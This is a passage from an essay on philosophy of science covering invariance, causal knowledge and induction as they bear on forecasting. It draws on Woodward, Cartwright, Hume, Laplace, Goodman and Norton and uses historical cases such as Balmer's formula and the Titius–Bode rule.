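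Koopmans argued that people's habits, technology and laws all change. One pattern of behaviour may be fairly stable over a given period, but it is much riskier to assume that a whole system of them is. Suppose a regularity depends on ten patterns, each with a 95 per cent chance of lasting another decade. If they change independently, the chance that all ten last is only about 60 per cent. The chance would be higher if the patterns tended to change together, and some changes might be too small to matter, but a forecaster who does not know the patterns cannot adjust for either possibility. Koopmans therefore called a regularity that nobody has traced to its sources "an instrument of unknown reliability".

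A pattern whose reliability is unknown may still be reliable, as Burns and Mitchell's results illustrate. They looked for changes over time in the length, size and timing of business cycles, using seven American series such as pig iron production and railroad stock prices. Although the organization of the economy had changed thoroughly over the period, they were surprised to find only slight signs of change in the cycles. The pattern had apparently outlasted many of the conditions in which it began.

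Koopmans suspected that the method was partly responsible. Individual cycles varied so much, apparently at random, that the tests, which were not very sensitive, could easily have missed a real change. This criticism is fair, and the same variation would have made it hard for a forecaster to predict when the next slump would begin, even if the average length of a cycle was stable.

If a more precise regularity had lasted through the same changes, that record would have been direct evidence that it was autonomous under those kinds of change, even without an explanation of why it held. The record would not have shown how the regularity would respond to a new kind of change.

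## Invariance, and the difference between forecasting and intervening

Haavelmo's measure of autonomy counts every change that a system might undergo. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls the same property invariance, but gives special weight to interventions. An intervention changes one quantity without disturbing anything else that matters, so that people can find out whether it causes a. second quantity that goes with it by seeing whether the second changes too. A relation that would break down under every intervention can still be useful for forecasting.

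### What counts as an intervention

Suppose doctors want to know whether a drug helps patients to recover. By Woodward's definition, giving it to some of them is an intervention on treatment, with respect to recovery, if it meets four conditions:

1. It changes whether those patients take the drug, and nothing else is responsible for that change.
2. The claim that the doctors are testing implies that this change will affect recovery.
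3. It affects recovery only through the drug, if at all, and does not alter how other causes of recovery work.
4. It does not coincide with other causes of recovery, except those through which the drug itself works.

A trial fails the third condition if patients know they are getting the drug and hope alone helps them recover. It fails the fourth if doctors choose healthier patients for treatment. But if the drug works by killing bacteria, a lower bacteria count in the treated patients doesn't spoil the trial.

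An intervention can be a purely natural process, not just a deliberate act. Woodward (1997) had already given a slightly shorter definition that allowed for this in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*.

The definition uses the word "cause", so it cannot explain causation to someone who has no notion of it. But the doctors can apply the definition without already knowing whether the drug works. They need to know how they chose the patients and what else affects recovery, so they test one causal claim by relying on others.

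### The barometer

Air pressure affects both a barometer's reading and the chance of a storm, but the reading does not affect the weather. To test this, Woodward imagined someone who uses a random number generator to choose a high or low reading, moves the dial there and nails it in place.

Suppose that over 200 days, the pressure is low on 40 days, with storms on 30 of them, and high on 160 days, with storms on 8. A working barometer reads low on exactly the 40 low-pressure days. During another 200 days with the same weather, someone tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to fix the dial at low or high. On average, each setting coincides with half of the low-pressure days, half of the high-pressure days and half of the storms.

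| | Storms when the reading is low | Storms when the reading is high |
|---|---|---|
| Dial free to move | 30 in 40 days (75%) | 8 in 160 days (5%) |
| Dial nailed in place | 19 in 100 days (19%) | 19 in 100 days (19%) |

While the dial is free, a storm is fifteen times as likely after a low reading as after a high one. Once someone nails the dial in place, a storm is equally likely whatever the reading. "If the reading were falling, a storm would come" is therefore true when the reading falls in the usual way and false when somebody moves the dial by hand. Woodward calls the statement a passive counterfactual in the first sense and an active counterfactual in the second.

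Forecasters can use a barometer as long as air pressure keeps affecting both the dial and the weather as it did before. The reading does not need to cause the weather. Someone who wanted to prevent a storm would need a relation that still holds when people set the cause themselves. The link between pressure and storms might be one, if anyone could control the pressure over a region.

The forecaster's relation can also fail when the barometer is working properly. If someone carries it 300 metres up a hill, the reading drops by about 35 hectopascals, roughly as much as in a severe storm, whatever the weather. Someone who knows why low readings precede storms can correct for the height, but someone who has only a long record from the bottom of the hill would expect a storm.

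### Degrees of invariance

Almost any pattern holds under some changes. Woodward's example is the statement that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes, which would have been true no matter who was leading China. But putting a penny in the pocket would not have turned it into a dime. The pattern does not hold under any intervention on whether a coin is in the pocket, so for Woodward it falls below the threshold for invariance. The link between the barometer and storms also falls below that threshold.

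Relations above the threshold can be more or less invariant. According to the ideal gas law, one mole of gas (a fixed number of molecules) obeys PV = RT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature and R a constant. The Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals added two corrections:

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

The constant a allows for the attraction between molecules, and b for the space they take up. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 10-litre container, the two equations give almost the same pressure, 2.46 and 2.44 atmospheres. If someone squeezes the gas into a tenth of a litre, the ideal gas law gives 246 atmospheres and van der Waals's equation about 70. The true figure is about 66. Van der Waals's equation is more invariant, because it holds wherever the simpler law does and in some conditions where that law fails.

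Two relations often each hold in some cases where the other fails. Woodward then judges them by the changes that matter most in their subject, which scientists in each field identify from the relations they have found to be invariant in the past. Physicists, for example, expect a fundamental law to hold when an experiment is moved to another place or time. Woodward thus relies on specialists' judgement in place of the measure of size that Haavelmo could not supply. This is reasonable in physics but less helpful where specialists disagree about what may change.

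Woodward was mainly concerned with explanation. He held that a relation explains an outcome by showing how the outcome would have differed if its causes had, and that only an invariant relation can do this. He did not claim that forecasting requires an invariant relation.

### Mitchell's scale and Lange's difference in kind

In *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, Mitchell (2000) argues that every scientific law depends on conditions that could have been different, and that laws differ in how stable those conditions are across space and time. She places the conservation of mass-energy at one end of a scale and a statement about the coins in somebody's pocket at the other, and sets no threshold between them.

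Most scientific generalizations lie between these extremes. Bodies near the ground accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared only because the Earth has its present mass and size. Mendel's law of segregation is that each gene of a pair goes into half of an organism's sex cells. Evolution produced this pattern and could undo it, and some genes already get into more than half. Mitchell still calls it a law, because biologists can use it to explain and predict wherever its conditions hold. She adds that the less stable a law's conditions are, the more information people need to apply it to a new case.

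Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, replied that a pattern can be very stable without being invariant. The faint radiation left over from the early universe has almost the same temperature everywhere, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, because the same early conditions produced all of it. If someone could warm it in one region, it would not become warmer anywhere else. The law of a rare kind of spring, by contrast, may apply in only a few places but continue to hold there under many interventions. Woodward's distinction resembles Haavelmo's between persistence and autonomy, since stability depends on which disturbances actually occur, while invariance depends on what would happen if someone intervened.

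Woodward's objection is sound if the aim is to explain the temperature of one region or to change it. But an astronomer can rely on the stable pattern to predict the temperature in a direction nobody has measured, so Mitchell's notion is closer to what a forecaster needs.

Lange (1999), in *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood*, rejects a single scale from accidents to laws. He argues that the invariance of a law is "different in kind, not in degree" from that of an accident. An accident can survive some changes that a law would not. In Lange's example, all the wires on a table happen to be copper. If copper had been an insulator, a law of nature would have failed, but the wires on the table would still have been copper.

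Lange therefore considers the laws as a set. He calls a set of truths stable if all of them would still have held under any supposition consistent with the set. He argues that the laws of nature and their consequences form a stable set, and that adding an accidental truth makes it unstable. Suppose that nobody ever strikes the matches in a certain book, and we add to the laws the fact that these matches all stay unlit. The supposition that someone strikes one is consistent with the enlarged set, because a damp match can be struck without lighting. But these matches are dry, so the struck match would have lit and the added fact would have been false. The enlarged set is therefore not stable. Lange (1999), in *Why Are the Laws of Nature So Important to Science?*, concludes that the laws form the only stable set, apart from trivial ones such as the set of all truths.

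Even if this is right, it does not help much with forecasting, because many useful patterns are accidents by Lange's standard. One of his examples is a tree on which all fifty pears are ripe. Another pear on the tree would have been ripe too, because it would have had the same weather, but the pears might not have been ripe if the spring had been cooler. A fruit grower needs to know how far this pattern extends, and a sharp line between laws and accidents does not answer that.

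### Cartwright's case against relying on causal laws

The American insurer TIAA, which serves college teachers, once wrote to Cartwright that its policyholders live longer on average than the customers of commercial insurers. The difference arises because college teachers tend to live long anyway, and buying a policy does not lengthen anyone's life. In 1979 Cartwright used this example to argue that people who want to act effectively need to know causal laws, not just associations.

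Thirty years later, Cartwright (2009) called that argument badly flawed. *How To Do Things With Causes* argues that causal laws are not an especially good guide to action either. Her first premise is that most are local and many are fragile. Pressing the lever on a car's floor makes the car go faster, but almost no other lever speeds up the thing it is attached to. Winding up a toy soldier makes it march, unless someone winds it too tightly. She also cites Lucas's argument about the effects of changes in economic policy.

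A policy can also disappoint even when the causal law behind it remains true. Cartwright's example is California's programme to reduce class sizes. In an experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s, pupils had learned more in small classes. California quickly reduced class sizes across the state, but according to Cartwright reading scores did not rise as hoped. Halving the size of every class takes twice as many teachers and classrooms, and the state did not have enough qualified teachers or suitable rooms. Poor teaching and poor facilities offset the benefit of smaller classes, and the most disadvantaged schools generally got the worst teachers.

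Suppose a small class raises a pupil's reading score by 4 points, an unqualified teacher lowers it by 8, and half the pupils get an unqualified teacher. The average change is 4 − 8/2 = 0. The programme doesn't change the average score, even though the causal law about class size holds for every pupil.

Woodward has a good answer to this case, which is that the programme changed the teaching as well as class size. It was therefore not an intervention on class size with respect to reading, and the causal law did not imply that scores would rise. An official who knew the effects of both class size and teaching could have added them and predicted the result. Cartwright can fairly reply that real policies are usually like this one. In *Causality, Invariance, and Policy*, she compares Woodward's interventions to surgical incisions, which suit controlled experiments but seldom resemble what a government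 does.

One remedy is to act only on causal laws that will survive the action. Cartwright's second premise is that some non-causal associations will survive it too. Her husband, the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, was about to retire from Oxford when Stanford offered him a job. He told her he would live longer if he bought TIAA insurance. Cartwright says he was right, because he would become eligible for the policy by becoming a professor in California, "freed from the miasma of the Thames Valley". The move would bring him both the policy and better health. Pilots rely on a similar non-causal association when they steer by keeping a needle centred on a dial, because the controls that centre the needle also set the aircraft's direction.

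From these examples, Cartwright concludes that "once we have invariance we don't need causality". This is true for someone who already knows that an association will hold when they act. But if Hampshire had got the policy while staying in Oxford, it would have done nothing for his health. To tell these two ways of getting the policy apart, he had to know that the move would affect his health and that the policy would not. Experience can sometimes replace such knowledge. A pilot, for example, can learn to trust the needle without understanding the wiring. When nobody has tried an action before, causal knowledge is one of the few ways to judge whether an association will still hold under it.

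Her third premise is that people can rarely recognize invariance in advance. Statisticians have tests for it, but these apply to a limited range of cases and show only whether a relation has held so far. Cartwright discusses a study of health and social status among elderly Americans by Adams, McFadden and other economists. After looking for causal links, they checked whether the correlations in one part of their data also appeared in another. They regarded this as only a weak test of whether the links would be useful for policy. Cartwright is too quick to dismiss such tests for coming after the fact, because all evidence about the future comes from the past. The more serious weakness is that the changes during the study may have been unlike the one a government now proposes.

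Cartwright's remedy is to look for the nomological machine behind the relation. The lever on a toaster can look just like the one on the floor of a car, so people can predict what pressing it will do only if they know which machine it belongs to. She criticizes the US Department of Education for advising schools that they could expect a programme to work if it had succeeded in two good trials in similar settings. A head teacher who doesn't know how the programme works cannot tell which similarities matter.

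This is sound advice, but looking for the machine still leaves the problem of recognizing invariance in advance. One of Cartwright's examples of learning about a machine is a gardening encyclopaedia's advice on seeds that may need either darkness or light. The gardener should sow them in the dark first, and move them into the light if they do not germinate. Here, too, the gardener learns what the seeds need only after sowing them. Knowledge of a machine's parts also rests on their past behaviour, and Woodward could add that it consists largely of further invariant relations, one for each part. Cartwright denies that the basic facts about what parts can do are further causal laws, because people can assemble the same parts in different ways and so create new laws.

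### Forecasting without intervening

This argument mostly concerns people who want to change something. Someone who only wants to predict what will happen next may not need an invariant relation. A trend over time doesn't qualify for Woodward's test, because his definition of an intervention requires that the same thing could take a different value of the variable, as a patient could take a drug or not. He doubts that this makes sense for turning a raven into a kitten, and it makes no more sense for the date, which nobody can change to see how a trend responds. By Woodward's standard, a curve fitted to a trend over time therefore explains nothing, but it may forecast as well as a barometer does.

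Cartwright argues that such a forecast can be reliable because the correlations within an arrangement shielded from outside disturbance can be just as stable as the causal relations. A barometer that stays sealed and in one place will keep predicting storms as long as pressure affects the weather in the same way.

Conditions can change even when nobody intervenes on the trend. The barometer's seal may start to leak, although nobody has touched the dial. Someone forecasting California's reading scores by extending a line through them would not have been setting policy, but the scores still depended on what the state did about classes and teachers. Such a forecaster has to predict the effects of other people's decisions, so causal relations matter as much to the forecaster as to the people making those decisions.

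Knowing the causal relations does not guarantee a better forecast. The econometrician David Hendry, whose work Cartwright describes, warns that even a very accurate causal model can be dangerous in forecasting, because the arrangement it describes may change. Hendry has developed other methods that forecast better during certain kinds of change, but he warns that they may not be suitable for planning.

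In a made-up example, a shop's monthly sales, in thousands of pounds, are 100 plus 5 for each advertisement. The shop runs 10 advertisements a month, so its sales are 150. Then a competitor opens nearby and sales fall by 40, to 110. A forecaster who keeps using the old causal model will predict 150 every month and be wrong by 40 every time. A forecaster who predicts that each month will be like the last will be wrong by 40 once, then right for as long as nothing else changes.

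Suppose each advertisement still adds 5 to sales, and the shop announces that it will run 20 next month. Sales will be 160. Repeating last month's figure gives 110, and the old model gives 200. A forecaster who starts from last month's 110 and adds 50 for the ten extra advertisements gets the right answer without knowing that the competitor exists.

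## Induction: what knowing the cause adds to a long record

A shopkeeper who expects next month's sales to match last month's is relying on the past. A shopkeeper who adds £5,000 to the forecast for each extra advertisement is also relying on the past, because the evidence that advertisements raise sales comes from earlier months. Philosophers call this reasoning from observed to unobserved cases induction. If people learn about causes only by induction, it is unclear how knowing a cause can support a forecast better than the record alone.

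### Hume's regress

In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the philosopher David Hume asked what reason people have to think that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. He considered a proof like those in mathematics, which would have to show that the course of nature cannot change, but anyone can imagine it changing without contradiction. He also considered an argument from experience, which might start from the fact that the future has resembled the past until now. But this fact supports the conclusion only if we assume that the resemblance will continue, which is what the argument was meant to show.

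Some philosophers reply that this circle is harmless, since there is nothing more basic than induction to appeal to. But as Henderson explains in *The Problem of Induction* (2018), the same kind of circle supports the opposite rule. People who always expect patterns to break have usually been wrong so far, so by their own rule they should expect to be right from now on.

Hume also answered the argument that past cases show a thing has a power, or as we might now say a mechanism, that produces some effect and guarantees it next time. He granted for the sake of argument that there was such a power, but asked "why in other instances you presume that the same power still exists". Experience shows at most that the thing had the power when somebody observed it. If someone replies that powers have always lasted, Hume can ask the same question about that regularity, and so on without end.

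Knowing the mechanism does not answer Hume's doubt about induction. An engineer who calculates when a spring will give way relies on tests of other pieces of the same metal, and Hume could ask why the next piece should behave like them.

Hume thought people make inductive inferences out of habit, not reasoning, but he did not recommend that they stop. His argument applies equally to a forecast of tomorrow's sunrise and a forecast of the price of tin in a hundred years, so it gives no reason to trust one more than the other. A forecaster who accepts induction still has to decide which inductions are better, and whether knowing a cause improves them.

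### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace tried to calculate how strongly a record supports the expectation that it will continue. One of his examples in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814) is an urn holding two balls, each of which may be black or white. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times. If both balls are white, this result was certain, and if only one is, its chance was 1/4. If the two possibilities were equally likely at the start, their probabilities are now 4/5 and 1/5. The chance that a third draw is white is therefore 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 9/10.

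For events in general, Laplace allowed the unknown chance of success, p, to have any value from 0 to 1, and treated all values as equally likely at the start. The probability of n successes in a row is pⁿ, so a long run of successes makes high values of p more credible. Averaging over all the values gives the chance of m further successes:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After seven successes, the chance of one more is 8/9, the chance of eight more is 1/2, and the chance of twenty-four more is 1/4. In general, a pattern that has never failed has roughly an even chance of lasting as long again. This gives a measure of the "adjacent" cases that Mill left vague.

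Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. The same formula gives only about a 20 per cent chance that it will rise every day for the next 20,000 years. The naturalist Buffon had used a different formula, in which the chance of failure halves with every success. After seven successes, the chance of failure is 1/128 by Buffon's formula and 1/9 by Laplace's, and the record alone does not determine which formula to use.

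Laplace's rule works only if the generating conditions stay the same or change in ways that don't affect p. Laplace pointed out that if we change the coin at every throw, "the past can shed no light upon the future". The order of the results must not matter either. As Henderson notes, after 90 white balls in 100 draws, the rule gives a chance of 91/102, about 89 per cent, that the next will be white. It gives the same figure if the ten black balls were the last ten drawn, although anyone watching would suspect that somebody had swapped the urn.

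A pattern that has always held can still be certain to fail the next time. Henderson mentions a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far. After 39 birthdays, the rule of succession gives a 40/41 chance that the person will be under 40 on the next one. Anyone who knows how ages work knows that the chance is zero, because the person will turn 40 that day.

The starting assumption also matters. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a pattern is exceptionless, and otherwise treats all values of p as equally likely. After seven successes, the probability that it is exceptionless rises to 8/9, and the chance of eight more successes is 17/18, or about 94 per cent, compared with 50 per cent from the same observations under Laplace's assumption. Henderson concludes that people may bring in what they already believe about the world through such starting assumptions.

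### Where the extra confidence comes from

Laplace wrote that the odds of another sunrise are "incomparably greater" than 1,826,214 to 1 for someone, such as an astronomer, who understands what regulates the days and seasons and sees that nothing at present can stop it. This agrees with Mill's argument from the causes of sunrise.

Knowing how a machine works can justify more confidence than its record alone, even though that knowledge also comes from induction. Suppose a new machine has worked seven times out of seven. Laplace's rule gives it an 8/9 chance of working the next time. An engineer then finds that it consists of three standard parts and works whenever all three do, and that each kind of part has worked 9,999 times out of 9,999 in other machines. Applying the rule to each part and multiplying the results gives about 99.97 per cent. The engineer relies on induction as much as someone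 who has only watched the machine, but has about 30,000 observations instead of seven.

The gain depends on the quality of those other records. If each part had worked only seven times, the same calculation would give (8/9)³, or about 70 per cent, which is less than 8/9. Dividing a machine into parts does not by itself raise the estimate, and a guessed-at mechanism may add nothing to a record of the whole. The engineer must also assume that the parts fail independently, that they behave in this machine as they did in others, and that nothing else affects whether the machine works.

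Hume's question therefore has a partial answer. Knowing the mechanism can support a forecast more strongly than the pattern's own record does, because it lets us use records from elsewhere. It also tells us which conditions to check. An engineer who sees a crack in a part can lower the forecast before the machine has ever failed.

### A straight line and a line that bends next year

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that even someone who accepts induction has to choose which pattern to extend. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. We expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green if we extend the first pattern, but blue if we extend the second. Philosophers call a pattern projectible if its past instances support its future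 ones. Goodman's problem is to explain why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not.

Different curves can fit the same readings equally well, as the two formulas for the spring did. Suppose a quantity has grown by 2 units a year for ten years. The readings fit y = 2t for all time just as well as they fit a curve that follows y = 2t until the end of this year and stays constant afterwards.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the new evidence's probability under each. Every reading was equally probable under these two formulas, so the ratio is 1. If the straight line was ten times as likely as the bent one before the readings, it is still ten times as likely after them, however many there are.

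More readings rule out lines that would have bent earlier. Suppose someone initially gives a line a 50 per cent chance of never bending and a 5 per cent chance of bending in each of the next ten years. After five years without a bend, the chance that it will never bend has risen to 67 per cent, and the chance that it will bend in the sixth year has risen from 5 to 6.7 per cent. The first is still ten times as likely as the second. A long record makes it more likely that a pattern is permanent, but it does not make any particular future break less likely.

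Choosing the straight line because it is simpler doesn't settle the forecast, since a line that is straight on one scale may be curved on another. Suppose trains covered a 120-kilometre route in three hours in one decade and two hours in the next. Extending the journey times in a straight line gives one hour for the following decade. Extending the average speeds, 40 and 60 kilometres an hour, in a straight line gives 80 kilometres an hour, or a journey of an hour and a half.

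Only knowledge from outside the record can show which of such forecasts is better. For example, a factory's output may have grown because the owner adds two machines a year. If a visit to the factory shows that there is no room for more, the bent line is the better forecast. Knowing the cause helps here, but so would records of how long similar factories kept growing.

### Norton's local facts

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that no general rule can decide which patterns to extend. He compares two inferences of the same form. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. The first inference is so safe that chemistry textbooks rely on measurements of a few samples, while the second is weak.

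Norton explains the difference with facts about the two materials. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties. "Wax" refers to various mixtures, which can melt at different temperatures. In Norton's view, every good induction depends on some fact of this kind about its subject, and that fact justifies the inference even if the person making the inference is unaware of it. Such facts can have exceptions. Sulfur, for example, is an element but has several forms with different melting points.

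On this view, forecasters can state the fact that would justify extending a particular pattern and then collect evidence about that fact, rather than asking whether extending patterns is reliable in general. Before modern chemistry, for example, nobody could easily tell which properties would be the same in every sample of a substance. Once chemists had learned which substances were elements and compounds, they could make much safer inferences from the same number of samples.

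The fact does not have to be a mechanism. Chemists knew that samples of an element are alike well before quantum theory explained why, and that was enough to justify the inference about bismuth. A forecaster therefore needs to know less on Norton's account than on Cartwright's, under which people should look for the machine behind a regularity. The forecaster still needs more than a long record, because the record for wax could be as long as the one for bismuth.

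Norton also claims to escape Hume's problem. The fact that justifies one induction rests on other inductions, which rest on further facts. He argues that nobody has shown this chain to be endless or harmful, and that it may stop at plain facts of experience. Henderson reports that Elliott Sober thinks such a regress still leads to scepticism, while Samir Okasha suggests that even an endless regress may be less bad than a circular argument. Norton has at least described how scientists actually defend their inferences, but the chain has to stop somewhere, and it is unclear whether a few bare observations could support anything as broad as the uniformity of elements.

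Another objection is that facts do not settle every dispute about induction. Steel (2005) argues in *The Facts of the Matter* that the main disputes depend on judgements about induction's proper standards and aims. Two engineers might agree on every fact about a dam and still disagree about whether it is safe to assume it will hold for another year, because one demands stronger evidence when a mistake could drown a town. Norton could reply that they agree about the probability and differ only about what to do. That reply works when the facts fix a probability, but otherwise the engineers also have to choose how to weigh weak evidence.

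### Laws as the ground of induction

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong and the British philosopher John Foster gave a more ambitious answer to Hume. Beebee (2011), in *Necessary connections and the problem of induction*, sets out Armstrong's argument in two steps:

1. All observed cases of F have been G. The best explanation is a law of nature under which being F makes it necessary to be G.
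2. If there is such a law, unobserved cases of F will also be G.

The second step is a matter of logic, so the argument's success depends on the first. The appeal of the first step is easiest to see when a coin lands heads twenty times in a row. We infer that the coin is biased, and we use the bias to predict the next throw. Saying that the coin always lands heads would not explain the run, because it only repeats the pattern and extends it to other throws. Armstrong thought that Humeans, who regard laws as mere regularities, have nothing comparable to the bias to infer.

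Beebee replies that the evidence concerns only what has happened so far, and that a connection that has held so far would explain it equally well. In her example, an injury to the striker Torres explains why Liverpool have failed to score against weak opponents this season, but it leaves open whether he will be back next week or never. Similarly, a necessary connection could explain every past case of a pattern without implying anything about the next one.

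Foster argued that a law limited to one period would be "more mysterious, inherently more puzzling" than a law for all time, because nothing would explain why it stopped when it did. Beebee answers that her explanation leaves open whether the connection will ever end, rather than naming a date when it will. She adds that a sceptic about induction has no reason to find a change in the laws more puzzling than their staying the same.

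She makes a similar reply to Brian Ellis, who held that things behave as they do because of their essential natures. On his view, anything that stopped repelling electrons would not be an electron. But that does not show that the particles we meet tomorrow will be electrons, rather than something that has only looked the same until now. Two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, look so alike that people call both jade.

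Beebee's argument refutes the claim that belief in necessary connections answers the sceptic. A Humean who believes that nature is regular at all times has as much reason as Armstrong to expect the next case to fit the pattern, and both can defend their beliefs only by induction. Humeans can also use mechanisms. They can explain why emus do not fly by their wing size and body weight, without mentioning necessity.

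Foster's point is more persuasive for someone who already accepts induction. In ordinary experience, most changes have causes, so a pattern is less likely to break for no reason than for some reason. But the football example shows how little this may help a forecaster. An injury explains the past season very well, but when the team will score again depends on when the injury heals.

Even if Armstrong were right, his argument would apply most directly to fundamental regularities, which do not depend on anything deeper. Most patterns that people want to forecast also depend on arrangements that no law guarantees. A forecaster who infers that a law lies behind a pattern has learned that the pattern is probably not a coincidence, but still needs to find out whether the conditions that produce it will last.

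### Balmer's formula

These views can be tested on two formulas that fitted their data before anyone could explain them. When hydrogen glows, it emits light at only certain wavelengths, which appear as separate lines in its spectrum. Johann Jakob Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, published a formula for them in 1885:

wavelength = 364.56 × m² / (m² − 4) nanometres

Here m is a whole number starting at 3. According to MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics, Balmer at first knew only Anders Ångström's measurements of four lines. He then used m = 7 to calculate a fifth, at the edge of visible light. He wrote that he "knew nothing of such a fifth line". He thought either the temperature was unsuitable for producing it or his formula did not hold generally.

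His colleague Eduard Hagenbach told him that Hermann Vogel and William Huggins had already measured this line and several more, some of them in the light of white stars. The table compares the formula with measurements listed in *Balmer's formula*, which come from Ångström for the first four lines and Vogel for the rest.

| m | Balmer's formula (nm) | Measured (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 656.21 | 656.21 |
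| 4 | 486.08 | 486.07 |
| 5 | 434.00 | 434.01 |
| 6 | 410.13 | 410.12 |
| 7 | 396.97 | 396.9 |
| 8 | 388.86 | 388.7 |
| 9 | 383.50 | 383.4 |
| 10 | 379.75 | 379.5 |
| 11 | 377.02 | 376.9 |

The formula matches the four lines Balmer used to within 0.003 per cent and the five he did not use to within 0.07 per cent. John Evershed later measured 31 hydrogen lines during a total solar eclipse. According to YourDictionary's *hydrogen spectrum*, all of them agreed closely with the formula once physicists corrected for the effect of air on wavelengths. Balmer died in 1898, fifteen years before the physicist Niels Bohr explained why the formula works.

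### The Titius–Bode rule

In the eighteenth century, the German astronomers Johann Titius and Johann Bode publicized a rule for the distances of the planets from the sun. In astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun, it is:

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × k

For Mercury k is 0, for Venus it is 1, and after that it doubles at each step.

| Body | k | Rule (AU) | Measured (AU) |
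|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 1 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 4 | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 8 | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 16 | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 32 | 10.0 | 9.58 |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 64 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 128 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

When Titius and Bode wrote, astronomers knew of six planets, and the rule left a gap between Mars and Jupiter. Astronomers then found Uranus about 2 per cent closer to the sun than the rule implied, and Ceres, the largest asteroid, in the gap. After these two successes, an astronomer could reasonably have taken the rule seriously, but its figure for Neptune's distance from the sun was 29 per cent too large.

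### What could have told them apart

Counting successes would not have shown which pattern would continue. Before Neptune was discovered, the Titius–Bode rule had fitted eight bodies, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 9/10 chance that it would fit the next. Balmer's formula had fitted nine lines once Hagenbach had checked it, which gives a chance of 10/11.

The accuracy of the fit was a better guide. As a rough test, suppose a worthless formula places each line or planet at random within 10 per cent of its true value. One hydrogen line is enough to fix Balmer's constant, and the formula then matches three more to within 0.003 per cent. The chance of that by luck is about 1 in 37 billion. Three of the original six planets are enough to fix the three adjustable numbers in the Titius–Bode rule (0.4, 0.3 and the doubling), and the rule then matches the other three to within about 5 per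 cent. The chance of that by luck is 1 in 8, so astronomers who tried a few dozen rules would probably find one that good.

Uranus and Ceres were stronger evidence because nobody had fitted the rule to them. On the same assumption, the chance that both would come so close by luck is about 1 in 40. The rule may therefore reflect something real. For example, planets on closely spaced orbits disturb one another, so it is not surprising that the surviving planets are widely spaced. But this is no reason to expect the spacing will always follow the same formula.

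Accuracy can show that a pattern is real without showing how it continues. The frequencies of the first, second and fourth hydrogen lines are in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32, again to within 0.003 per cent. These look like overtones of a single note, and many physicists before Balmer searched spectra for such ratios. But on this scale the third line falls at 30.24, which is not a whole number. According to MacTutor, Arthur Schuster showed in 1881 that the approach was inadequate. The ratio follows from Balmer's formula, so it was not a coincidence. But those three lines fit both the overtone theory and the formula, just as the emeralds fit both "green" and "grue", and only the other lines could show which to extend.

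Background knowledge also supported Balmer's formula better than the rule for planetary spacing. All his lines came from the same element, and Norton's fact about elements made it reasonable to expect hydrogen to behave the same way in a laboratory and in a star. Each planet is a separate body with its own history. Astronomers already knew that Newton's laws allow a planet to orbit at any distance, so the spacing had to depend on how the solar system had formed, which is the kind of collocation that Mill distrusted. They therefore had a reason to doubt the rule from their partial knowledge of the causes, although nobody knew why it had worked so far.

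Balmer's formula also required a smaller extrapolation than the Titius–Bode rule. As m increases, Balmer's lines crowd together towards 364.56 nanometres, only 11 per cent below the shortest wavelength he started with. The Titius–Bode rule puts each new planet about twice as far from the sun as the last, which left far more room for error. The smaller range does not by itself explain Balmer's success, because his errors were more than a hundred times smaller than 11 per cent.

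A careful observer could have used all these clues without knowing what produces either pattern. The clues would have justified considerable confidence in Balmer's formula and only moderate confidence in the Titius–Bode rule. The right clues are easier to choose now that we know which formula failed, and two cases cannot show how often such clues mislead. But Balmer's formula does show that it can be reasonable to extend a pattern before knowing its mechanism.

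Bohr's 1913 explanation still added a good deal. In his model, an electron that drops from level m of the hydrogen atom to level 2 releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/m²) electronvolts, and converting this energy into a wavelength gives Balmer's formula. The model also accounted for series of lines that end at other levels. As Spectroscopy notes, Balmer had suggested that other whole numbers in his formula might give further series, but the formulas that fit those series also needed a different constant.

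The model also explained why physicists had seen only about twelve of Balmer's lines in laboratory tubes, while astronomers had found many more in light from space. At level 33, which produces the last of Evershed's 31 lines, the electron is about a thousand times as far from the nucleus as at the lowest level. In a denser gas, neighbouring atoms are too close together to leave room for so large an orbit. Someone with only the formula might have taken the lines' absence in the laboratory as evidence against it, whereas Bohr could say that they would appear if the gas were thin enough.

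## Mechanisms that mislead and regularities that outlast their causes

Bohr's model improved predictions about hydrogen because it was close enough to the truth. But a mechanism that is merely plausible can make predictions worse, and some regularities last even when the parts that produce them change. Both facts are reasons not to require a known mechanism before relying on a pattern.

### Drugs that suppressed a warning sign

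After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that an increase in these beats is associated with a fourfold higher death rate. In the 1980s doctors had two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed the beats very effectively. Many doctors were convinced by the argument that extra beats can lead to a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm, so removing them should prevent deaths. Earlier trials had not shown that such drugs saved lives.

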